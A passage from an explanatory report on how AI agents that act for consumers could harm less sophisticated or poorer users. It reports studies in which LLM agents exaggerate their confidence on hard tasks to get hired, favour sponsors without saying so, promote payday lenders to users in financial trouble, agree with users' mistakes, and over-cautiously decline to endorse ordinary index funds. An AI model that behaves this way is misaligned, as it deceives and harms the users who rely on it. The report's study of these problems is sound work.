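| Total cost with $10,000 of care | $9,400 | $6,200 |

The cheaper plan saves $1,800 in a healthy year and costs $3,200 more in a bad one. With only those two possibilities, it would cost less on average if the chance of a bad year was below 36%. A healthy person would therefore usually save money with it.

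But someone living from one pay cheque to the next may not have $7,000 and may put off treatment to avoid the bill, while a wealthy person can pay it from savings. On this view, the agents recommended the most protection to the people who needed it least, although wealthy people can also more easily afford the premiums.

The agents probably did not make underinsurance much worse, since they lowered the average premium for struggling users by only $14 a month. But half of those users had a chronic illness. If an agent had information that a user was ill and had no savings, it should perhaps have recommended more cover than it would have without that information. The average premium doesn't show whether the agents recommended more cover to the users who needed it.

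### Overstated confidence

An agent that exaggerates its chance of success can harm users of any income. In the model that Arghal and colleagues use, a user can do a task alone, which always works but takes effort, or pay an agent a smaller fee to try it. The user should delegate if

chance of success > 1 − (cost of own effort − agent's fee) ÷ value of the finished task

Suppose a finished task is worth $100, doing it alone costs $60 of effort, and the agent charges $20. The user should delegate if the agent has more than a 60% chance of success. If the agent succeeds at 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, then compared with doing the task alone, delegating leaves the user on average $30 better off when the task is easy and $30 worse off when it is hard.

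If an agent honestly reported high confidence only on easy tasks, the user would delegate only those. The agent in Arghal and colleagues' model is paid even when it fails, so it has a reason to report high confidence on hard tasks too. They prove that honest reporting is not stable in a two-round version of the model. If users believed every report was honest, they would blame failures on bad luck, so the agent could exaggerate without damaging its reputation.

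The table shows how much a user would gain from 100 tasks, compared with doing them all alone. It uses the invented prices above and the rate at which the LLM exaggerated in the experiment, 56% of hard tasks.

| Agent and user | 30 tasks easy | 50 tasks easy | 70 tasks easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest agent | $900 | $1,500 | $2,100 |
| Exaggerating agent, naive user | −$276 | $660 | $1,596 |
| Exaggerating agent, sophisticated user | $0 | $660 | $1,596 |
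| Exaggerating agent, user who assumes only 30 tasks are easy | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The naive user believes every report, while the sophisticated user knows how often the agent exaggerates. If 50 tasks are easy, the agent reports high confidence on 78, including 28 hard ones. The sophisticated user knows this but can't tell which 28 are hard, and works out that each of the 78 has about a 68% chance of success. That is still high enough to delegate, so the sophisticated user makes the same decisions as the naive one and gains the same $660.

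Sophistication helps when the agent is weak. If only 30 tasks are easy, the agent has just a 56% chance of success when it reports high confidence. The sophisticated user stops delegating and avoids the naive user's $276 loss, but misses the $900 an honest agent would have provided.

This is why even a fully informed user could have avoided less than a third of the naive user's loss in the experiment. The unavoidable share of the loss rose from 59% when one agent in ten was honest to 95% when nine in ten were. When most agents are honest, even a well-informed user should usually believe a confident report, and so will sometimes believe a false one.

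In the last row of the table, the naive user gains $1,596 from a strong agent, while a sceptical user who wrongly thinks the agent is weak delegates nothing and gains nothing. Naive users also did better than sceptical ones in Arghal and colleagues' calculations once about three quarters of agents were highly able. Someone who learned to distrust AI from an older model could therefore lose more by refusing to use a better one than a trusting novice loses by believing its exaggerations.

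In the model, users can always do the task themselves, which is often untrue of novices. If a novice would otherwise have to leave the task in the example undone, delegating even a hard task would be worth $10 on average after the fee. The novice should delegate everything, so the exaggerated reports would do no harm. Such reports do the most harm to people who could have done the work themselves, unless a failed attempt costs more than the fee.

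The researchers also gave the LLM real multiple-choice maths questions without telling it the odds. Among answers it gave with at least 90% confidence, 87% were right when they only asked how confident it was, but 74% were right when it stood to earn a fee for being hired. The users in these experiments were simulated, and an agent whose instructions don't mention a fee may exaggerate less.

### Paid placement

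Companies can also pay to have an AI recommend their products. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, and that Google already showed them with its AI-generated search answers.

People who use free services are the most likely to see advertisements. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users and over 50 million paying consumers, which suggests that roughly 94% don't pay. They are not all poor or unsophisticated, and many could afford a subscription, but people with little money are less able to pay to avoid advertisements. But advertising may also fund a better free assistant. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) points out that limiting advertisements would reduce commercial interference but also cut the revenue that makes it profitable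 to improve the service.

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how far models would favour a sponsor over a user. They told 23 models to act as a travel company's booking assistant and suggested, without insisting, that they favour certain airlines. Each model then had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a similar one at about half the price. Eighteen models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

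As with wealth-based steering, the models recommended the expensive option more often to users who seemed richer. They recommended it to 64% of users whose requests suggested high social status and 49% of those whose requests suggested low status. But poorer users could lose a larger share of their wealth. Maier and colleagues repeated the test on an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and stated each user's wealth. The model recommended the sponsored flight about 71% of the time to users with $5,000 and 90% of the time to users with $200,000. That flight cost roughly $750 more, so following the recommendations would cost users with $5,000 about $530 on average, or 11% of their wealth. Users with $200,000 would lose about $680, or 0.3%.

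Some models also promoted sponsors more often to poorer users. In another test, the user had already chosen an airline that was not a sponsor. Llama 4 Maverick, when it reasoned before answering, brought up a sponsored alternative with 53% of low-status users and 31% of high-status ones. Gemini 3 Pro showed the opposite pattern, with 66% for low-status users and 93% for high-status ones. Which users pay more may therefore depend on which model a company chooses. Across all the models, about 65% of the replies that brought up a sponsored flight did not make clear that it was sponsored.

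Paid placement does the most damage when the product is harmful. Wu and colleagues instructed models to promote payday lenders, which offer short-term loans with very high charges, if this was necessary for the user's benefit. They then had a user in serious financial trouble ask for advice. Of the ten models whose results they show, nine promoted the lenders at least 60% of the time. The exception, Claude 4.5 Opus, almost never did, which shows that a model can follow ordinary sponsorship instructions and still refuse harmful ones.

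Maier and colleagues similarly found that ten open models promoted payday loans in 958 of 1,000 trials. However, they counted any reply that named a lender or used a phrase such as "payday loan" as promotion, and checked only 30 replies for warnings against the loans, so the true rate could be somewhat lower.

If a lender charges $15 for every $100 borrowed for two weeks, someone who borrowed $500 and renewed the loan for six months would pay $975 in charges and still owe the original $500. Wealthy users would rarely ask a question that led an AI agent to recommend such a loan, so people already short of money would bear nearly all of this cost.

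### Can users tell when a recommendation is sponsored?

A skilled user can avoid much of the steering by wording the request carefully. Maier and colleagues added one sentence to the user's flight request, telling the model to list every flight in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. Across the ten open models, the share of sponsored recommendations fell from 47% to 1%. Asking the model to act as an independent travel adviser reduced the share only to 20%.

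The successful sentence also told the model to choose by price, so the table may explain only part of the effect. The sentence would be less useful for products that differ in quality. The researchers also did not test how many people would think of writing it. If half of experts and 5% of novices did, about 24% of experts and 45% of novices would receive sponsored recommendations.

Users are unlikely to take precautions against bias they don't suspect. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read eBooks to choose one from a large catalogue. The researchers randomly selected a fifth of the books as "sponsored" and promoted them in different ways. Afterwards, they asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the service had favoured. The detection score is the share of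 the books a participant named that were sponsored, averaged across participants, with anyone who noticed no bias counted as zero.

| How the service promoted the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine ranked them near the top | 22% | 3% |
| Chatbot listed them first | 27% | 4% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people to choose them | 61% | 18% |
| Chatbot did the same, with "Sponsored" labels and a warning | 56% | 35% |
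| Chatbot tried to persuade people without their noticing | 41% | 10% |

A fifth of the books were sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored one about 20% of the time. Placing sponsored books first made little difference to that rate, while persuasion roughly tripled it. Labels and a warning made no statistically significant difference to what people chose.

The chatbots praised the sponsored books, but criticising or neglecting the other books, by adding caveats or describing them flatly, was more closely associated with success. A shopper who didn't already know the other books would have had trouble noticing this.

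Salvi and colleagues do not report results by skill, and suggest that future research examine AI literacy. But only 22% of participants noticed any bias when the chatbot openly tried to persuade them. Even if sophisticated users were twice as likely to notice, more than half of them would have missed it, so sophistication probably offers only partial protection.

The participants may not have lost much. They were about as likely to keep their book instead of taking a dollar no matter how the service had promoted it, perhaps because the researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so these were as good as the others. Similar persuasion could cost people far more if the sponsored product were an expensive fund or loan, though they might choose more carefully when more money is at stake.

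### Agreeing with the user's mistakes

Models can also harm users by telling them what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. A flattering answer does little harm when the user is right, so people with more mistaken beliefs are at greater risk. They may also be less likely to suspect a problem. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes research in which people trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased.

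People may judge an adviser more by its manner than by its advice, even when it doesn't flatter them. In a laboratory study of 64 people, *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025), participants preferred an extroverted LLM adviser even though it gave worse advice.

A novice may still be better off with a flattering adviser than with none. *A Rational Analysis* also cites a study in which models from seven families agreed with a user's incorrect opinion 64% of the time on average. Suppose a novice is wrong on about 40% of financial questions and an expert on about 10%, and both accept any correction the model offers. After asking the model, the novice would still be wrong on about 25% of questions and the expert on about 6%. The novice would miss far more corrections than the expert, but the gap between their error rates would shrink from 30 percentage points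 to 19.

That calculation assumes that agreement doesn't change what the user does. If the model's agreement persuades a novice to put $20,000 into a bad investment rather than $2,000, the flattering model could easily be worse than no adviser.

Investment fraud is a severe test of whether an AI acts in its user's interest, because victims are often already convinced that the investment is good. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (Powdthavee, 2026) tested seven LLMs on investments ranging from index funds to obvious frauds. Some of the simulated investors asked for an honest opinion, while others said they were already enthusiastic. The models endorsed none of the frauds in their first replies, and warned enthusiastic investors about as strongly as neutral ones.

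Members of the public who played the adviser endorsed 13% to 14% of the frauds, even though more than three quarters of them scored 4 or 5 on a financial literacy scale. They were not professionals, but many people with money problems ask family and friends for guidance. A chatbot may give these people safer advice about a suspicious investment than their family and friends would.

Some models weakened their warnings when the investor pushed back. GPT-4o mini's warnings fell by 2.3 points on a scale from 0 to 5 after one reply from an investor who still wanted to go ahead, while Claude's and Gemini's became slightly stronger. The models could also be too cautious. They endorsed ordinary low-risk investments, such as an S&P 500 index fund, only 44% of the time, compared with 78% for the human advisers. Someone who holds only cash might therefore get too little encouragement to invest.

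Models seem easier to sway on questions without obvious danger signs. In *The Price of Agreement*, Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues (2026) asked eight models questions about companies' financial reports and added invented details about the user's preferences that pointed to a wrong answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three of the models.

| Model | No information about the user | User said the first answer was wrong | Misleading preferences in the prompt |
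|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 91% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89% | 83% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 71% | 24% |

Open disagreement did much less harm than information about the user's preferences. More than half of each model's wrong answers in the last column did not mention the preferences' influence, so users would often have had no sign that anything was wrong. The harm was smaller when the models found the same preferences through a memory or personalisation tool, with GPT-5.2 getting 79% right and Claude Opus 4.5 getting 73%.

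Zhao and colleagues designed the preferences to mislead the models, so an ordinary user's profile would probably do less damage. The questions were also about company accounts, not personal finances. Still, the contrast with Powdthavee's results suggests that flattery is more dangerous when users make everyday mistakes than when they face obvious frauds. A model might reject a fund that promises impossible returns, yet help a user who likes technology shares to buy more of them. People who already invest badly would then get the least correction from an agent that remembers their preferences.

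### Who can detect each problem, and who pays

The entries below cover only the losses caused by misalignment. Some users who bear these losses would still be better off with the agent than without it.

| Type of misalignment | Who can detect it | Who pays most |
|---|---|---|
| Steering by wealth | Users who compare the recommendation with the full list of prices | Wealthy users, especially those who set no price limit |
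| Overstated confidence | Experienced users can learn how often the agent exaggerates, but not which reports are false | Nearly all users who could do the task themselves, with naive users losing somewhat more |
| Paid placement of ordinary products | A minority of users, although asking for a neutral comparison can prevent much of it | Users of free services; richer users often lose more dollars, and poorer users a larger share of their wealth |
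| Paid placement of harmful products | Users who already know what the product really costs | People in financial trouble |
| Flattery | Users who doubt their own view enough to check it elsewhere | People with the most mistaken beliefs |

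## Do users with better agents gain at the expense of the rest?

An agent that serves its user perfectly can still cost other people money. If it finds its user a lower price, the seller may recover the difference by charging more to customers who have no agent. If it bargains well, the person on the other side pays more or receives less. Unsophisticated people could therefore lose from delegation even if they never use an agent.

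### Customers who pay for other people's discounts

In a cross-subsidy, inattentive customers overpay and so fund better deals for attentive ones. *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) explains why competition doesn't eliminate this pattern. One of its examples is a printer whose maker hides the price of ink.

Suppose a printer costs $100 to make. Half of the customers don't think about ink when they choose a printer, and the maker later earns $80 from each of them by selling overpriced cartridges. The other half buy compatible ink elsewhere, so the maker earns nothing more from them. Competing makers will cut the printer's price to $60, because $60 plus an average of $40 from ink covers the cost. The unaware customers then pay $140 and the aware ones $60, on top of what the ink costs to produce.

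An honest rival could sell the printer for $100, charge a fair price for ink and warn everyone about the other makers. But a customer who understood the warning would do better to buy the $60 printer and use compatible ink, so the honest firm would pay to educate customers and gain none. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing", and it persists in their model even when advertising is free.

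An AI agent could break the curse, because its maker doesn't sell printers and can earn money by warning customers about the ink. The customers it warned would pay less, but other customers would pay more. If agents warned half of the unaware customers, printer makers would earn an average of only $20 per printer from ink and would have to raise the printer's price to $80. The newly warned customers would pay $80 instead of $140. Customers who already knew about the ink would pay $20 more than before, as would unaware customers without an agent, whose total would rise to $160.

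### Who subsidises whom in mortgages

Mortgages provide some of the best evidence on cross-subsidies, because the sums are large and researchers can see who failed to act. In the UK, a borrower typically pays a low "discounted" rate for the first few years, then a higher "reset" rate unless they refinance (replace the loan with a new one). *Refinancing cross-subsidies in the mortgage market* (Fisher, Gavazza and colleagues, 2024) studied £470 billion of UK mortgage debt in the first half of 2015. Borrowers were paying the reset rate on 35% of it, and that rate was on average 0.52 percentage points higher than the discounted rate.

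To measure the subsidy, the researchers modelled a market in which everyone paid the same rate and nobody had to refinance. They set that rate at the average of what borrowers were already paying, which was 0.16 percentage points a year above the discounted rate and 0.36 below the reset rate. Compared with the single rate, borrowers with an average-sized loan of each kind were saving about £225 a year on the discounted rate and paying about £400 more on the reset rate.

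The money went from poorer households to richer ones. A single rate would have lowered interest payments for households up to roughly the 80th percentile of income and raised them for the highest earners. It would also have let more low-income households afford a mortgage.

Lack of sophistication explains only part of this pattern. Poorer borrowers have smaller loans, so they gain less by refinancing. Cutting the rate by half a percentage point saves £150 a year on a £30,000 loan and £1,500 on a £300,000 one. Fisher and colleagues estimate that refinancing, including the hassle, cost the poorest borrowers less (£1,896 on average) than the richest (£6,515). Many poorer borrowers may still have decided, reasonably, that the saving wasn't worth the trouble. An agent that made switching almost effortless would change that decision, and would also help people who had forgotten to switch.

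Research on Denmark also suggests that both hassle and inattention matter. Andersen, Campbell, Nielsen and Ramadorai (2020) found that some Danish borrowers were waiting for a larger saving, while others went through periods when they didn't think about their mortgage. An agent that monitors rates would help with inattention even if the borrower still had to fill in the forms.

### What happens when agents do the switching

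An example shows why it matters how many people have an agent. Suppose a lender has 100 borrowers with equal loans. Sixty switch promptly and pay 4%, and the other 40 never switch and pay 6%. The lender earns 4.8% on average and needs that much to cover its costs.

| | Borrowers who already switched | Borrowers whom agents switch | Borrowers who still don't switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 4% | None | 6% |
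| Agents switch all 40 | 4.8% | 4.8% | None |
| Agents switch 20, and the low rate stays at 4% | 4% | 4% | 8% |
| Agents switch 20, and the high rate stays at 6% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 6% |

If agents switch everyone, the borrowers who used to pay 6% save 1.2 points and the prompt switchers lose 0.8, so both groups pay 4.8%. If agents reach only half of the inert borrowers and the lender keeps the low rate at 4% to attract new customers, it has to charge the remaining 20 borrowers 8%. Each of them would pay £3,000 a year more on a £150,000 loan because other borrowers had acquired agents.

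The lender could instead raise the low rate to 4.5%, and the 20 borrowers left behind would pay no more than before. Competition makes this harder, because new customers compare lenders by their low rates. But an 8% rate might attract a regulator's attention or prompt some of the remaining borrowers to switch.

Other borrowers would not have to pay more if the lender had been making excess profits. If its costs were only 4%, it could let agents switch 20 borrowers, keep both rates unchanged and still earn 4.4%. Agents are therefore most likely to hurt other customers in competitive markets, where firms already use the money from inattentive customers to fund discounts for attentive ones.

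*Refinancing Frictions, Mortgage Pricing and Redistribution* (Berger, Milbradt and colleagues, 2024) estimates such effects for the US, where most borrowers have a fixed rate for the whole loan but can refinance when market rates fall. Lenders mostly can't charge slow and fast refinancers different starting rates. Over time, the fastest group pays a rate about one percentage point lower than the slowest group does. The slower borrowers tend to be younger and have lower incomes and credit scores.

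The researchers then modelled a mortgage that refinances automatically whenever rates fall, which is close to giving every borrower an agent that never misses a chance to refinance. Lenders would raise starting rates by about 1.1 percentage points in response. The borrowers slowest to refinance would still pay an average rate 0.7 points lower over the life of the loan, saving about $1,400 a year on $200,000, but they would have saved 1.2 points if starting rates had not changed. Of the five groups of borrowers, the two fastest to refinance would pay more than they do now.

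Higher starting rates would also make it harder for people who can barely afford a home to get a loan. Almost a fifth of borrowers would exceed a common limit on debt payments relative to income, so they might have to buy a smaller house or find a larger deposit. Anyone who couldn't get the loan would miss the lower rates later. The model's automatic mortgage also avoids the cost of issuing a new loan each time. Borrowers whose AI agent refinanced through ordinary lenders would still pay that cost, so they might gain less.

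A partial improvement is closer to the third row of the example. In an Irish experiment, letters reminding borrowers that they could save money raised the share who refinanced within six months by 5.4 percentage points. Berger and colleagues calculate that a similar increase in attention across the US would raise starting rates by about 0.35 percentage points. A borrower who still never refinanced would pay that increase for the whole loan, or about $700 a year on $200,000.

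The people without AI agents would probably be poorer and less sophisticated than those with them. Wealthier and more sophisticated customers were more likely to accept the German brokerage's free advice, and the Indian robo-adviser's users were already more active investors. If AI agents spread in the same way, the least sophisticated borrowers could be the last ones still paying for everyone else's discounts. If banks or employers instead switched people by default, those borrowers would be among those who gain most.

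### When one agent bargains better than another

Even if everyone has an agent, people with worse agents may still be at a disadvantage. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with 69 of the company's employees, who let AI agents buy and sell their belongings in December 2025.

Claude interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy, their prices and how they wanted their agent to behave. Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for that person's agent and gave each participant a $100 budget. The agents then advertised goods, made offers and agreed deals on the office messaging system without consulting anyone.

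Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Participants didn't know about this difference. After they answered a survey about all four sets of results, Anthropic revealed which market was real, and the participants exchanged the goods. Every agent in the real market used Opus, and together they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

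People with the stronger model did better in the mixed markets.

| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more |
| Price received when selling the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price paid when buying the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Chance that an item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher, but not statistically significant |

Half of the goods sold for $12 or less, so a difference of about $2.50 was substantial. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

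The participants hardly noticed the difference between the models, even though they were well informed and worked for the company that made both. A person who sees a single price has little to compare it with. Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both sides, and the averages were 4.05 for deals by Opus and 4.06 for deals by Haiku. Among the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance.

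The weaker agent may still have been worth having. Someone whose agent sold the bicycle for $38 got $27 less than they would have with the better agent, but $38 more than if the bicycle had gone unsold. The price difference was also a transfer, since the buyer gained what the seller lost. The two missing deals were a different kind of loss, because a sale that never happens may benefit nobody.

The results come from a small group of volunteers trading cheap goods with colleagues. Anthropic didn't make the market especially competitive, and people might bargain differently with a stranger or a company. The price estimates cover only completed deals, so they may be too high if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities. Because the experiment assigned models at random, it provides no evidence about who would end up with the weaker ones. In an ordinary market, that would depend largely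 on who paid for an agent and who knew which one to choose.

### Better models or better instructions?

The model an agent used mattered more than whether it was told to bargain aggressively. Some participants gave that instruction, but it made no significant difference to whether their goods sold or how much they paid as buyers. Aggressive sellers received about $6 more per item, mainly because they had asked for higher prices to begin with. After Anthropic adjusted for this, the remaining difference was about $1 and not statistically significant.

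Imas, Lee and Misra reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Agentic Interactions*. They asked each participant to write instructions for an AI agent negotiating over a used Toyota, both as the buyer and as the seller. Participants could test their instructions in simulated negotiations as often as they liked. Without a deal, the seller could trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000. A price of $19,000, for example, would leave the seller $1,000 better off and the buyer $3,000 better off.

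Everyone had the same goal, because a better result meant a larger bonus, so differences in taste should not have affected the results. If agents made everyone an equally good negotiator, any remaining differences would have come only from randomness in the model's answers.

Results varied at least as much when agents negotiated as when people negotiated for themselves. Participants' personal characteristics, such as gender and personality, explained about 17% of the variation, even though the agents had no information about them. The wording of the instructions explained about 63%. Switching to better models made little difference. Imas and colleagues call the ability to get an agent to pursue one's goals "machine fluency" and suggest that it could become a new source of inequality.

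Anthropic acknowledges the tension between the two findings. One likely reason for it is that Claude interviewed the participants in Anthropic's experiment, while people in the car experiment had to write a whole strategy themselves. An interview can draw out what a person forgets to mention, and Ellis and Huang found that Claude described people's preferences better than the people themselves did. Anthropic also tested only one difference in participants' instructions, whether they had asked for aggression. Other differences may have mattered, and a sample of 69 people could easily miss a moderate effect.

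A larger competition supports the view that instructions matter. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025), participants wrote and refined prompts for agents, which then took part in more than 180,000 negotiations. Warm agents did better on all the main measures, though dominant agents were especially good at claiming a larger share of the value. A novice who told an agent only to be tough might therefore do well on price but worse overall.

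Machine fluency differs from financial sophistication. A good negotiator may know nothing about index funds, and some of the links between personal traits and results were the reverse of those in negotiations between humans. Delegation could therefore change who loses as well as how much they lose. But people who struggle to describe their finances to a chatbot are probably not unusually good at writing negotiating strategies.

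### Bargains that help both sides

When two people bargain over the price of a car, the seller loses every dollar the buyer saves. But in many negotiations, agents can also find trades that help both sides. If one person values a red chip at 50 cents and a green one at 20 cents, and another values them the other way round, each gains 30 cents when the first trades a green chip for the second's red one.

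In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people play a trading game in groups of three. Each player had private values for chips of different colours and could propose trades to the other two. In one game, players could ask an AI to suggest a move. In another, they could get its feedback on a move they had thought of, and in a third they could let it move for them. The same model provided all three kinds of help, and players chose on each turn whether to use it.

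Groups' total gains increased significantly only when players had the option of letting the AI move for them. When players received suggestions or feedback, they often changed or ignored the AI's proposals and made worse ones. Yet 44% of players preferred the suggestions, and 19% preferred full delegation.

When someone delegated, the players who weren't using the AI gained too, by 21.6%. The AI proposed better trades, and other players could accept them. An unsophisticated person could benefit from a neighbour's agent in the same way, for instance if it offered to swap parking spaces on terms that suited both.

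The result depends on both the game and the AI's behaviour. These agents tended to propose trades that others wanted to accept, but an agent told to take as much as possible might not. All players had access to the same model, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when only wealthy people have a strong agent.

### How agents could widen inequality

*Agentic Inequality* argues that three differences between users will matter: whether they have an agent, how good it is and how many they can run. People with access to an agent may still lack the money, language or digital skills to use it. Quality includes reliability, speed and access to other systems as well as intelligence, so a very intelligent agent that can't access its user's bank account may be less useful than an ordinary one that can.

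The number of agents could matter in ways that have no close equivalent among earlier consumer tools. A wealthy user could have hundreds of agents search, negotiate and apply for things at once. But the benefit of extra agents often shrinks quickly. Suppose quotes for a repair are spread evenly between $1,000 and $1,200. The expected price of the cheapest of *n* quotes is

1,000 + 200 ÷ (*n* + 1)

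A person who gets one quote pays $1,100 on average. An agent that gets nine lowers this to $1,020, and a team that gets 99 lowers it by only another $18, to $1,002. For this kind of task, a cheap agent provides most of the benefit of an expensive team.

Users with better agents can gain at the expense of others when people compete for the same thing. If only one flat is available at a low rent, a user whose agent replies a second later than a rival's gets nothing. In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect agents to start bargaining much earlier than people would, for example by looking for a summer rental 18 months ahead, and to conduct many negotiations at once. They also warn that when applying for jobs takes little effort, applications can swamp employers and make good candidates harder to find. A job applicant without an agent could then lose out even if their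 application was as good as before.

Prices will help determine who gets the better agents. Companies have a reason to offer everyone a cheap basic version and charge more for stronger reasoning, greater reliability or large teams of agents. *Agentic Inequality* therefore predicts that many people will have basic agents but that inequality will continue in the most valuable uses. It also argues that people with fewer alternatives may depend on their agents more, so a poor-quality agent or a service interruption would hurt them more. For example, an agent's bad legal advice is less likely to harm someone who can also call a lawyer.

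The gap in quality may also shrink. The best human negotiators are expensive because there are few of them and each can work for only a few clients, whereas a company can copy software at almost no cost. But Shahidi and colleagues note that an agent may perform better when it uses more computing power. People might then spend more on an agent when more money is at stake, as they do with lawyers. If both sides of a dispute did this, their advantages could cancel out, and both would have spent more.

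### Could cheap agents weaken sellers instead?

People who worry about unequal agents can overlook the inequality that already exists between customers and companies. A phone company designs contracts for millions of customers, while each customer spends perhaps half an hour choosing one. Shahidi and colleagues think agents have the best chance of lowering prices in markets like this, where firms profit because customers misjudge how much they will use. A basic agent could correct that mistake for an unsophisticated customer, and a wealthier customer's better agent might save little more.

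*Agentic Inequality* accepts that widely available agents could compare prices, expose deceptive charges and negotiate for people who can't afford professional help. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* goes further, arguing that agents could challenge unfair charges, manage subscriptions and switch users between services. They could even help customers with the same complaint find each other and leave together, so a company that could ignore one of them might have to respond to thousands.

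Agents can provide these benefits only if they can access the companies' websites. Many platforms ban automated visitors, block them or give them worse service, and often don't distinguish a customer's agent from a malicious bot. Amazon has sued the AI company Perplexity over agents that use Amazon's site. *The Agentic Web* reports that the preliminary ruling points towards requiring agents to have the platform's permission as well as the user's.

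If platforms exclude independent agents, customers will have to use the platforms' own. Shahidi and colleagues compare these to rented bowling shoes, which are easy to put on but belong to someone else. A platform's agent may have better data and need no setup, but it can also steer customers towards products that earn the platform more. Unsophisticated users seem more likely to accept whichever agent appears on the screen, so they could miss much of the benefit even when many good independent agents are available.

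Companies can also change their prices. The internet made comparison much easier, but large price differences for similar products persisted. Sellers may respond to agents by making prices harder to compare, or by using what an agent reveals about its user to charge each person as much as they will pay. An agent that told a seller its user needed a flight tomorrow for a funeral would give away most of its bargaining power. Sellers will have agents too, and a user with a basic agent could face a company with the best one available.

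### Does better technology reward skill?

Earlier financial technology gives some evidence on who might gain more. *Fintech advances can intensify investor inequality* (Langton, 2023) describes a working paper that the economist Roxana Mihet and two colleagues wrote for the Bank for International Settlements. They used Bank of Italy data from 2004 to 2020 and found that as financial technology improved, sophisticated investors pulled further ahead of unsophisticated ones in both returns and the share of their savings in risky assets.

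Sophisticated investors can use better technology to get better data and find profitable trades. Technology narrows the gap between them and other investors only if everyone can get it and use it about equally well.

The argument depends on whether technology amplifies a user's skill or replaces it. As an illustration, suppose an investor's gain equals the technology's quality multiplied by their skill, and that an expert's skill is 0.8 and a novice's is 0.2. If the quality doubles from 1 to 2, the expert's gain rises from 0.8 to 1.6 and the novice's from 0.2 to 0.4. Both are better off, but the gap between them doubles from 0.6 to 1.2. If the technology instead made the decision itself and gave everyone at least 1.2, the novice would gain six times the original 0.2 and the gap would shrink.

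In the car negotiations, AI seemed to multiply users' own skill more than replace it, since the agents' results depended heavily on the people instructing them. Replacement seems a better description of what happened to Baldinger's investors, because those with the least diversified portfolios improved the most. The Italian data mostly predate LLMs and cover many technologies that only helped people who already knew what to do with them, so they don't settle which pattern AI agents will follow.

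Investing also differs from borrowing or shopping because a novice can avoid much of the competition with professionals. Some traders can beat the market only if others do worse than it, so better AI for professionals puts amateurs who pick stocks at a greater disadvantage. But someone who holds a low-fee index fund earns roughly the market's return however good the professionals' agents become.

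## Which safeguards protect users who cannot check their agent?

An index fund protects novices without requiring anything of them, but most safeguards against bad agents require more of the user. Disclosing a conflict of interest, for example, helps only users who notice the disclosure, understand it and act on it. A limit on hidden charges, however, also helps users who don't know it exists.

In the earlier example, an agent skims 1.0 percentage point of return a year, and a novice has a 10% chance of catching it while an expert has an 80% chance. Suppose a disclosure raises those chances to 15% and 95%. Or suppose a rule cuts the skim to 0.3 points without making anyone better at catching it.

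| Safeguard | Novice's expected loss | Expert's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Disclosure | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Limit on the skim | 0.27 | 0.06 |

In this invented example, the disclosure saves the expert 0.15 points and the novice 0.05, so it widens the gap between them. The limit saves the novice 0.63 points and the expert 0.14. Experiments suggest that real disclosures can do worse than the one in this example.

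### Disclosing conflicts of interest

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people guess the value of jars of coins they had seen only briefly and from a distance, and paid them more for accurate guesses. Each person got a suggestion from an adviser who had examined the jar up close. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was high.

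Advisers with a hidden incentive to push guesses up suggested about $20 on average, and the people they advised guessed about $17. When the guessers knew about the incentive, the advisers suggested about $24 and the guesses rose to about $18. The guessers discounted the advice more heavily when they knew, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, and they earned less than people whose advisers had kept the incentive hidden.

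*The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found that when an adviser disclosed a conflict of interest, people trusted the adviser less but felt more pressure to follow the advice, partly because refusing might seem like an accusation. The pressure fell when they could decide in private. People may worry less about offending a chatbot, so this problem could be smaller with AI.

Disclosures can also confuse people. In a 2004 experiment, Lacko and Pappalardo, economists at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), asked mortgage customers to compare loans. Customers who saw what the broker would earn were more likely to choose the more expensive loan.

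Disclosure seems to work best when it changes what advisers do. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers who could avoid a conflict of interest were more likely to do so if they would otherwise have to disclose it. This protects even clients who never read disclosures. An AI company might turn down a referral fee to avoid having to disclose it, but a company that depends on advertising would find this harder.

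In the sponsored-book experiment, the closest test with AI, labels and a warning did not significantly change what people chose. In *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) argue that disclosure is even less useful with agents, because the user may never see the options the agent rejected.

### Asking for consent

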